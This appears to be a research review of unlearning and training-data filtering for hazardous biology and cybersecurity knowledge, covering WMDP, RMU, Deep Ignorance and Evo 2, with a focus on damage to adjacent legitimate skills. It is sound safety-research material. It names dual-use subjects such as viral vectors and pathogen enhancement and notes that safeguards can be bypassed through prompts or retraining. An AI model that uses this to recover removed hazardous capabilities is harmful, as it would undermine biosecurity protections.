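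### Measuring the overlap inside ordinary models

*Where, What, and How to Forget* describes a way to measure how much hazardous and useful knowledge overlap in a finished model. The method pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and records the difference in the model's internal activity. It then finds the few directions that account for most of these differences. Eight directions covered about 76% of the variation. It finds another set of directions from text that the model should still handle well, and compares the two sets:

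overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r

Here r is the number of hazardous directions and the θs are the angles between the two sets. An overlap of 0 means the two sets are perpendicular, and 1 means the hazardous directions lie entirely within the useful ones. Across three models and three subjects (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity), the overlap ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of less than 0.01 with a set of 32 others. The measured overlap is well above this baseline, though the baseline is rough because real activity doesn't fill the space evenly.

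The figure probably understates the problem for a vaccine laboratory. The questions in each pair share a topic, so subtracting one from the other removes the knowledge both need. The result is closer to the difference between a hazardous question and a harmless one than to all the knowledge a hazardous answer requires.

The paper's unlearning method uses this geometry by removing, at each forgetting step, the part of the gradient that lies along directions important for useful text. This is meant to make g_r·g_f zero, so that forgetting has no first-order effect on the retained loss. The gain was small. With accuracy on hazardous questions at around 43%, the model kept 95.7% of its general ability with the correction and 94.8% without it. Some damage remains because of errors in estimating the directions and effects beyond first order.

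The share of weights the method edited made a larger difference. When it changed 1% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general ability. Changing 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points, while general ability fell by another 4.3 points.

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, are more optimistic and describe each capability as corresponding to a small set of directions in the model's weights. They add a rank-2 change, built from two directions, to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this takes about 8,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. They train these numbers until the model assigns about equal probability to right and wrong answers on the target task, with a penalty for changing its activity on general text.

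In a Llama model with one billion parameters, this change cut accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation and moral reasoning. The average score on 24 varied tasks went from 50% to between 47% and 50%. Higher-rank changes did not consistently remove more.

This is decent evidence that a small edit can disable a skill, but weaker evidence that the skill itself is small. Disabling a skill doesn't show which parts of the model it shares with other skills. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that directions other than their two might also work, and a drop of 20 points leaves much of the skill intact. They also found that the edits for related tasks resembled one another, which suggests that damage would fall on the closest skills, where an average over 24 tasks would hide it.

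### The argument that dual-use knowledge cannot be separated

Measurements like these describe particular models. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that there is a problem with removing dual-use knowledge from any capable model. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Much of the knowledge behind a dangerous capability is harmless when taken piece by piece.
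2. A capable model can put the pieces together. After unlearning one chemical synthesis, for example, it may work out the same route, or another one, from the chemistry it kept.
3. Removing the capability reliably therefore means removing the pieces as well.
4. Beneficial work depends on the same pieces.
5. So any removal thorough enough to be reliable will damage beneficial work.

They conclude that unlearning can be at most a partial solution for controlling capabilities. They are more hopeful about using it for privacy, where the target is a set of identifiable records and nobody has to guess what a model could rebuild.

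Step 2 is an empirical claim that will hold for some skills and not others, because a model can have all the parts of a skill and still fail to combine them. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment on composite tasks, networks that had learned the parts often learned the whole, but they had examples of the whole to learn from. Combining the parts is harder without such examples. Still, better reasoners can do more with the same parts, so Step 2 will probably hold more often as models improve.

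Step 3 has a larger gap. Removing one irreplaceable piece is enough to prevent an assembly, so the argument holds only if every such piece is widely useful, and some may not be. Biologists would have to determine whether pathogen enhancement depends on a technique that hardly any harmless project uses, since measuring the model can't settle this. Even if it does, the model might derive the missing technique from what remains, so step 2 applies again.

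Another reply is that skills are more separable inside a model than the argument suggests. The overlap of 0.19 to 0.32 is only partial, Fu and colleagues disabled skills with very small edits, and, judging by the Wikipedia models, training can probably reduce entanglement. These are good reasons to doubt that removing virology must also damage a model's history or grammar skills. But they don't affect step 4, because the vaccine laboratory would still need the virology knowledge even if the model stored it completely separately.

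Rinberg and colleagues distinguish unavoidable spillover from incidental spillover. Spillover is unavoidable when a model can rebuild the capability from harmless fragments of knowledge, because a clean removal has to take those fragments too. It is incidental when, for example, unlearning suppresses two ideas together only because they often appeared in the same training documents. Better methods and less entangled models can reduce incidental spillover. For the spillover that remains, a developer has to either decide who bears the loss or keep the knowledge and restrict who can use it.

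The argument is convincing against anyone who promises to remove a broad dual-use skill without damaging other skills. But it can't be used to estimate how large the damage will be, and a boundary that makes the model 2% less useful to a vaccine laboratory is very different from one that makes it 80% less useful.

### Predicting damage from the text

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage before running the unlearning. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. For each of the 100 forget sets, they ran the unlearning and measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. They did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using three unlearning methods.

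In all six combinations, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on the rest of the topic and smallest on other topics. Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.20 times its old value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the rest of the topic and 2.42 times on other topics. It was run without a retain set, so nothing offset the damage. The two gentler methods were NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions with the target words made less likely. These methods raised perplexity on the forget set to between 1.05 and 1.65 times its old value, so they caused less damage overall but also less forgetting.

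That makes the raw numbers hard to compare, and Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

damage ratio = ln(perplexity after / before, outside the forget set) / ln(perplexity after / before, on the forget set)

The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, so this is the rise in loss elsewhere for each unit of rise on the target. A ratio of 0 means no damage, 1 means that the other text suffered as much as the target, and anything above 1 means that it suffered more. For gradient ascent on Llama, the averages give

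same topic: ln 3.80 / ln 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 ≈ 0.81

other topics: ln 2.42 / ln 5.20 = 0.884 / 1.649 ≈ 0.54

These two results are only illustrative, because each divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratios for the separate forget sets. They are still high, since the method added about half a nat of loss on unrelated topics for every nat it added on the target.

The one-step formula leads to the same quantity. With no retain set, the adjacent loss changes by s k g_a·g_f and the forget loss by s k g_f·g_f, so the damage ratio is initially (g_a·g_f) / (g_f·g_f). In the vaccine example, that would be 0.6.

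The ratio also depends heavily on the measure. In a separate check, the team gave the Llama model multiple-choice questions about the passages before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Dividing the last two drops by the first gives ratios of about 0.39 and 0.31, roughly half of those calculated from perplexity. Accuracy on the forget set fell by only 9.3 points even though perplexity there rose fivefold, so the model had forgotten much less than the perplexity figures suggest.

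To predict the ratios, the team computed 80 features of the texts. Some describe a single set, such as how long its passages are or how similar they are to one another. Others compare the forget set with the text on which the team wanted to predict damage. The team trained three standard statistical models on nine topics and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different topic each time.

R² measures the share of the variation in damage that the predictions account for. In the tests that left out one of the nine topics, the best predictor for each combination reached an R² between 0.53 and 0.87. On the tenth topic, the range was 0.58 to 0.89. These figures somewhat overstate how well the predictors work, because each uses the best of three predictors, chosen after the results were known. One predictor for gradient ascent on Qwen fell from 0.87 to 0.26 on the tenth topic.

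Features that compare the two sets mattered most, especially the distance between their centres. A sentence-embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the centre of a set is the average of its lists. The further apart the centres were, the less damage the team saw. The risk of removing a forget set therefore depends on which skill might be damaged, so a developer's estimate has to specify that skill.

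Su and colleagues recommend using the method to rank candidates from most to least harmful, but how well it does this is less clear. For UNDIAL, they report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 on both models in one place (1 is a perfect ranking), but 0.59 in a comparison on Llama that should use the same test. The distance between centres alone scored 0.60 in that comparison. The full set of features beat distance alone for gradient ascent (0.54 against 0.43) and NPO (0.56 against 0.35).

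The predictor needs no unlearning run for a new forget set, but training it required the results of 90 earlier runs, so it would be worthwhile for someone comparing many boundaries on one model. It may not work on a different model, since text features can't measure entanglement, and the Wikipedia models differed fourfold in collateral damage on identical text. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and they kept the training settings fixed.

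### Checking distances inside the model

Distances measured in the model's representations may predict the damage better, because they reflect which examples that model represents similarly. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, made language models forget facts about real people and measured how much the answers to other questions changed. Performance fell more on retained examples that were closer to the forget set inside the model, as Dolgova and Stich's theory predicts. The distances changed by only 1.1% on average during unlearning, and the order of the examples stayed almost the same, so a developer can measure them once, before starting.

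Xu and colleagues used the distances to decide which examples to protect. During unlearning, they sampled the nearest retained examples more often and reduced this extra weight steadily with distance, reaching zero at the edge of a chosen neighbourhood. The score on neighbouring facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting stayed about the same. The model had scored 87.6 before unlearning, so most of the damage remained.

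Work on image models also suggests considering the category's neighbours early, when choosing which parts of the model to edit. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes methods that first locate the parts of a model most responsible for the forget set and then edit only those. Choosing the parts without looking at the retained data caused more damage to the most similar retained images, though the absolute damage was not large. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) is more theoretical. It uses measures of coherence between retained and forgotten data to predict whether gradient-based unlearning will converge or diverge, which would be useful to know before starting a run.

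The most direct way to estimate the damage is to try a single step of removal. Dolgova and Stich copy the model, take one gradient-ascent step on the forget set, and measure how much accuracy falls on retained examples at each level of similarity. They use the result to choose how many neighbours to draw on when repairing the damage, but a developer could run the same test once for each candidate boundary, with questions from a vaccine laboratory among the retained examples. Each test requires one gradient computation on the forget set and one pass over the test questions, and the result reflects whatever entanglement the model has. Like the formula, the test covers only the start of the process, so it is better for ranking boundaries than for predicting the final damage. It can't rank data filters, because the damage from a filter arises during pretraining. The nearest equivalent for filters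 is to train small models on the filtered text and compare them.

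## Filtering training data with wide and narrow categories

Shilov and colleagues trained the same 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with a narrow biology filter, a wide one and no filter. Their experiment is the most direct test of filter width so far. The Wikipedia text came to 3.7 billion tokens.

### Biology alone, or biology with its neighbours

The narrow filter removed only the articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labeled as biology, which held 3.7% of the tokens. The wide filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects most likely to contain some biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on the remaining articles.

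To compare the results, the team trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted a curve for each group of subjects, loss = α × C^(−β), where C is the training compute. The curve converts each loss into a compute penalty, which is 1 minus the compute ratio that Roland and colleagues use:

penalty = 1 − (unfiltered loss / filtered loss)^(1/β)

Because β is small, a modest rise in loss becomes a large penalty. If β were 0.1, for example, a loss 5% higher than normal would mean a penalty of 39%.

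| Test articles | Narrow filter | Wide filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Widening the category removed very little extra biology but much more of the adjacent subjects. The model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model 5% of the way through its training with the narrow filter, and 4% with the wide filter. On the adjacent subjects, the equivalent point in training fell from 93% to 33%, so anyone who wanted to keep medicine would choose the narrow filter.

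The table probably overstates the wide filter's damage a little, though. The same classifier sorted the test articles, so the bacteriology in an article on an antibiotic counts as medicine. When the wide filter removes that bacteriology, the table records the loss as damage, but a developer worried about pathogens would consider some of it a success.

The narrow filter's 7% penalty on adjacent subjects might also grow with better labels. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect filter would harm those subjects more, because it would also remove the biology inside articles on medicine.

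The negative penalties mean that the filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects. Because the training budget was fixed, they were trained on more history and geography in place of the missing science. A developer with no more good text to add might not see this improvement.

### Selective gradient masking

The last column of the table is for selective gradient masking, the team's version of gradient routing. It uses the same labels as the narrow filter but assumes that they have missed some biology. Until the team deletes the reserved weights at the end, training differs for three groups of articles:

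- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes predictions, but the team sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero.
- On a random 10% of the rest, which the method treats as reliably free of biology, the team switches off the reserved weights while the model makes its predictions, so that it learns to manage without them.
- On the remaining 90%, which the method treats as unlabelled, the model trains as usual.

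The unlabelled group matters because it will contain biology that the classifier missed. In their bilingual experiment, where the target was Spanish, the team measured how much the model learns from missed text. They hid the labels on 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the hidden amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

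On Wikipedia, masking removed more biology than the wide filter and did much less harm to adjacent subjects. Compared with the narrow filter, it cut the surviving biology from about 5% of normal training to 1%, but raised the penalty on adjacent subjects from 7% to 38%. That tradeoff could be worth it for a weapons-related skill but is hard to justify for anything less dangerous. Masking also made the model less efficient at learning general subjects, by 5% in one part of the paper and 6% in another, which would be expensive in a large training run.

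A developer could keep the version from before the deletion for vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. With the settings in the table, that version was also bad at biology, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights had learned any. A looser variant also let biology text update some of the shared weights. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The version for vetted users was therefore much more useful, but the public version retained more biology than either filter would have left.

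The team repeated the experiment with military topics as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. The trade-offs were much the same, so the result is not specific to biology. The experiment also shows how imprecise a wide subject filter can be, since one that removes all biographies to exclude those of generals also removes those of poets.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

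Unlike most Wikipedia articles, ordinary web pages often cover more than one subject. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label the tokens in a collection of educational web pages and found that only 23% of the pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, and only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. If the flagged pages were of average length, a document filter would remove non-medical text equal to 9% of the collection. The filter would also leave medical text on at least 59% of all pages.

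They compared document filtering with both kinds of token filtering, masking and removal. Masking stops the model from learning to predict the medical words, but the model can still use them to predict what follows, so it may learn some of their meaning. Removal replaces the words with placeholders, which hides them completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

A filter can seem less damaging just because it removes less, so the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of classifier thresholds, filtering from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in medical loss, token filters always harmed the models' biology performance less than document filters did.

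The gap was largest in their biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold, and token removal slowed it more than 7,000-fold. A 30-fold slowdown is a compute penalty of about 97%, close to the 95% and 96% for the whole-article filters on Wikipedia. The two studies used different text and model sizes, so the similar results are somewhat reassuring.

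The figure of 7,000 probably makes token filtering look better than it is, because the method directly changes the loss used to calculate that figure. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions and open questions about health. Exam scores were near chance with either kind of filter, so the open questions were more informative. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave a muddled answer about contaminated food, while the model trained with token masking gave bullying and social media as causes.

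Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on the other sciences or the humanities. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can remove a very wide category and keep the neighboring subject, but the result depends on how the researchers divided the two.

### What counted as medical

Rathi and Radford based their definition mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later used as tests, and on what would be useful in a clinic.

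| Medical | Not medical |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, diagnosis and treatment | Public health and epidemiology |
| Virology, immunology and pathology | Biochemistry and genetics outside medicine |
| Neurology | Psychiatry and psychology |
| Human physiology | Everyday mentions of the body |
| Medical devices and the drug industry | Pregnancy and childcare |

Some of these choices are surprising. The definition includes a page on the measles virus but excludes one on how measles spreads through a city. It also separates neurology from psychiatry.

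The most important choice here was to count virology and immunology as medicine, so the "biology" that survived includes neither. The researchers also removed medical tokens from the biology papers before measuring the model's loss on them, so the small decline in biology performance describes only the material outside their boundary. A vaccine laboratory would have lost most of what it needed from the model, and the researchers would have counted that as successful removal.

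### How good the labels have to be

Nobody can label billions of tokens by hand, so Rathi and Radford started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They had language models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover a whole phrase. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which they ran on the full collection.

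Not every subject will have such convenient features, so the researchers tried a cheaper method, in which a language model labelled whole sentences or documents and each token inherited that label. A token classifier trained on these coarse labels made a slightly worse filter, and the gap grew with model size, but the filter still worked. A developer who can label only whole documents may therefore still be able to filter tokens.

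Whether data is filtered by document or by token seems to matter more than the classifier's score. The document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89) but made the worse filter. The scores come from different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped a share r of its labels at random, the error rate became 0.11 + 0.78r, so flipping 5% of the labels raised it to about 15%. Even small increases like this made the filter much less effective, though further errors had progressively smaller effects.

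A developer with a poor classifier can still set a very low threshold, because a large enough model can learn the other subjects from the remaining data. But for a model of any given size, a very low threshold reduces performance on everything.

Settling the boundary early also matters. When models trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run, filtering was only about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start. A developer who notices a missing topic halfway through training has therefore lost much of the benefit of adding it to the filter.

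### A keyword list for hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* studies the removal of a capability closer to those developers fear. EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, included extra scientific papers and instructions.

The team built the keyword list from 15,231 papers on topics related to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper and then checked which were relevant to biological risk. The team kept a term only if these papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses in a collection that also included general biology. A random sample of the 6,178 remaining terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunodeficient mice" and "bioinformatics", and a paper from a vaccine laboratory could easily contain two of those.

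The strong filter removes any document with two or more terms. The weak filter does the same in the main phase of training, but in the final phase it passes the document to a classifier, which can put it back. The team released another model for which the classifier made the final decision in both phases and removed only documents that scored above 0.5. For the weak filter, they had set this threshold at 0.0105 to be cautious.

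| Version of the filter | Documents removed in the main phase | Documents removed in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: keyword list only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: classifier added in the final phase | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Classifier in both phases, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

*Deep Ignorance* reports that the project's keyword list had 44% precision and 98% recall and removed over 8% of the data. Shilov and colleagues attribute the precision and recall figures to the project's classifier instead. The project team measured precision and recall on a labelled test collection, not on the training data.

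The test collection had 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were on hazardous topics. The keyword list caught about 10,600 of these and missed about 200. It also flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, more than two thirds of them, so about 44% of the documents it flagged were on hazardous topics. Many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged, which made the test hard.

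The keyword list's precision was probably much lower than 44% on the real training data, because more than a third of the test collection was hazardous and very little of the web is. The main phase had about 410 million documents, of which the list removed roughly 34.5 million. For 44% of those to be hazardous biology, about 3.8% of the whole collection would have to be. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 0.94%. If that is close to the true share, only about one in nine of the removed documents was hazardous, and around 30 million were harmless. This estimate is rough because nobody has labelled the full collection, but the real precision is unlikely to be anywhere near 44%.

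The weak filter removed documents from the final phase that included a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that Covid cut short, a news story on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. This is partly because the language model that labelled some of the classifier's training data was instructed to mark borderline documents as hazardous and to lean the same way on technical text about Covid. Losing the basketball article hardly matters, but the filter also removed a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients and a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs, which support the adjacent skills that a medical user would want.

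### What the filtered models could still do

EleutherAI tested hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP. Models could guess many of the answers without reading the question, so the team made one multiple-choice set that left those questions out. In another set, the model never saw the options together, and the team checked to which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either set. The general score is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

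| Main phase | Final phase | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

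With the options hidden, every filtered model scored close to chance. Adding the classifier in both phases spares many harmless documents, yet it gave almost the same result as keywords alone. The extra documents the keyword list removed seem to have contributed little to hazardous knowledge, much as the wide Wikipedia filter removed little extra biology.

Almost all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Each row shows results for one trained model, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

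Removing perhaps 30 million harmless documents had no clear effect on the general average, but hardly any of the questions in that average concern the knowledge in those documents. The team also separately tested high-school and college biology, and reports only minor effects on its general measures, including this one. But it left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because they overlap too much with the hazardous questions. As in the medical experiment, the skills closest to the target were not tested separately.

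A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When researchers included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Attackers can exploit this, but developers could also give vetted users a library of the missing papers. That might restore some of the help a vaccine laboratory had lost, though answering questions about one abstract is much easier than working out why a culture keeps failing. Filtering generally resists retraining much better than unlearning does, but someone with enough relevant text can still teach the model the missing material through further training.

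When Chen and colleagues filtered text about actual weapons, the model kept its useful abilities. The filter cut the model's margin over guessing by 33%, which would take a score on a four-option test from 40% to 35%. This is a modest drop compared with the medical filters, which took their models almost to chance. One possible reason is that a model can learn to answer many of the questions on such a test from ordinary chemistry and biology, which a narrow filter leaves in. The classifier may also have missed some of the target text.

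### What small models and stand-ins cannot show

None of the language models built for these experiments could have helped much in a laboratory. The Wikipedia model was too small for a test like WMDP to be informative, and the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got only 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions. The experiments show how filtering affects a model's knowledge of facts and its prediction of text. It is still unknown whether filtering also removes the skill of planning a laboratory experiment or fixing one that is going wrong, and how much of that skill a legitimate laboratory would lose.

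It is also unclear whether filtering will work better or worse on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues share this worry, citing research on data poisoning that found the number of bad documents needed to affect a model stayed about the same as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter with 98% recall could be enough for a small model but not for a large one.

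The stand-in subjects are probably easier to separate from other text than the real targets are. Medicine has its own vocabulary and fills much of the web, while pathogen enhancement is rare and uses the same words as vaccine research. Rarity also lowers precision, as with the keyword list, because even a filter with a low false-alarm rate flags many more harmless documents than dangerous ones.

Choosing the category to fit the test makes it easier to see whether a filter works, but a good score then gives little information about threats that the test leaves out. The medical definition followed the exams, and the *Deep Ignorance* keywords came from papers that included the sources of the WMDP questions. EleutherAI says it did not try to settle where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge.

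### Leaving out viruses by their host

Some developers have filtered training data to remove a real target from publicly released models. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of written language, and their developers worry that someone could use them to design a virus. Evo 2, whose larger version has 40 billion parameters, learns from DNA from across the tree of life. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, its developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses.

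Genomes are much easier to label than web pages. Databases usually record what kind of virus a genome comes from and what that virus infects, so a developer can filter genomes without a keyword list or a classifier. The developer still has to decide how wide a category to exclude, and descriptions of Evo 2 differ on which viruses were left out of its training data. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes the excluded group as viruses that infect humans. The developers' account of the Evo models describes a wider group: viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This group includes viruses of crops, livestock, insects and fungi, but not viruses that infect only bacteria. If the wider description is correct, someone breeding virus-resistant tomatoes would lose a good deal of relevant data that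 the narrower exclusion would have kept.

The host a virus infects is also a poor measure of its danger. A filter based on host treats smallpox the same as plant viruses, most of which are no threat to people, and the modified human viruses that gene therapies often use to carry genes into a patient's cells.

Arc Institute says its team made sure that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. But other researchers trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states, and it predicted the effects of viral mutations, and even virulence, about as well as a probe trained on a model without the exclusion. This may be because viruses depend on the machinery of the cells they infect, and the hosts' genomes were still in the training data. If so, widening the category to more viruses would not help much, and removing the hosts as well would leave very little of the model.

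## Unlearning in a trained model: damage just outside the category

Unlike data filtering, unlearning starts from a trained model, so developers can use it on a hazard discovered after training. Much of the research on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses the category defined by *The WMDP* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) *Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The paper provides 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, text for models to forget, and an unlearning method called RMU.

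### The category behind WMDP

The questions are a proxy because a public test can't contain the information its makers fear most. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware. The highest is directly usable information, such as instructions for producing smallpox. The questions cover the middle level, which includes expert virology and the reverse engineering of software. They reasoned that a model without the middle level would have difficulty providing the highest, and they wanted the model to keep the lowest.

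| Part | Questions | Main topics |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Dual-use virology, reconstructing and enhancing viruses, viral vectors, past bioweapons, getting around controls |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Background knowledge, reconnaissance, finding and exploiting weaknesses, keeping control of a machine |
| Chemistry | 408 | General knowledge, procurement, synthesis, purification, deployment, avoiding detection |

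Some decisions about the boundary were difficult. Viral vectors, the modified viruses used in gene therapy, account for 228 of the biology questions. The team acknowledged their medical value but judged that the public would gain little from wide access to the information. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because removing it would hurt the people who prevent accidents. They wrote chemistry questions but did not remove chemistry knowledge from the model, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general ability.

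The biology forget set consists of the scientific papers the team used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "fuzzing" and "red team". A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content about attacks, and the team kept those that scored at least 9. Defenders also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program unexpected input to find its bugs. A detailed enough passage about fuzzing could enter the forget set even if it was written for defenders, while a textbook overview would not.

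The main test of what should survive was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, college and professional subjects.

### The two terms of the RMU loss

RMU trains the model to minimise the sum of a forget term and a retain term:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

forget term = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget text

retain term = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain text

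Here h_new(t) is the hidden state for token t at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and h_old(t) is the hidden state for the same token at the same layer of an untouched copy. The double bars with the 2 denote squared distance.

The forget term pulls the hidden state for every token of forget text towards the same point, c·u. Here u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets the point's distance from the origin. Li and colleagues found that the size of the hidden state mattered more than its direction. They believe that later layers can't properly process such large values.

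The retain term penalises any change to the hidden states for retain text, and α sets the strength of that penalty. For Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the team applied the loss at layer 7, with c set to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They changed weights only in that layer and the two before it.

A vaccine paper in neither set does not appear in either term, so the effect on it depends on how the changed weights process similar text. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Even a crude rule such as "scramble anything that reads like a virology paper" would nearly satisfy both terms, because few Wikipedia articles read that way.

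Li and colleagues had collected retain sets closer to the forget text, one of general biology papers and one of ordinary programming material. They used Wikitext instead because RMU worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text. With similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to forget. They acknowledge that Wikitext didn't specify exactly what RMU should keep.

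### What happened to virology and computer security

The team used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three models. Each cell shows the percent accuracy before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
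| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Accuracy on college biology and computer science held up fairly well, but accuracy on virology fell to about chance in Zephyr and Yi. Both models lost a larger share of their above-chance accuracy on ordinary virology, which is harmless, than on hazardous biology, the target. Zephyr started 38.7 points above chance on hazardous biology and lost 32.5 of them, or 84%. On ordinary virology, it started 27.4 points above chance and lost 26.5, or 97%.

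WMDP separates the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep partly by level, since its questions need expert knowledge and the team hoped to preserve general knowledge. But RMU also removed knowledge of virology and computer security that Li and colleagues describe as introductory. The damage therefore depended more on subject than on level, and a student could no longer get a first lesson in virology from the model.

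The split by level also leaves the harmless expert virology that a vaccine laboratory needs untested, because it belongs to neither the hazardous questions nor the introductory ones. The team expected unlearning to remove some of this knowledge. They suggested giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virology researchers.

### How a broad exam hides the damage

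All three models lost only one or two points on MMLU as a whole, because few of its questions are close to the target. If p is the share of questions on adjacent skills, then

change in average = p × change on adjacent questions + (1 − p) × change on the rest

Suppose 3% of the questions are adjacent, the model loses 50 points on those, and nothing else changes. The average falls by 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points, for example from 60% to 58.5%. The model may have gone from excellent to useless in the subjects closest to the target, even though the fall in the average looks minor.

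The formula also gives the largest local loss that a limit on the average allows. If a developer accepts any model whose average falls by no more than 2 points, its score on the adjacent questions could fall by up to 2 / 0.03, or about 67 points. On a narrower exam, the same damage lowers the average in proportion to the exam's share of adjacent questions. If a fifth of the questions on a biology exam were adjacent, the 50-point fall would lower its average by 10 points.

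### Questions written for the boundary

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) introduced WMDP++, a benchmark whose questions are all close to the target. The language model GPT-5.2 sorted the hazardous biology questions into 25 topics and wrote four safe questions on each. Doing the same for cybersecurity gave 100 safe questions per domain.

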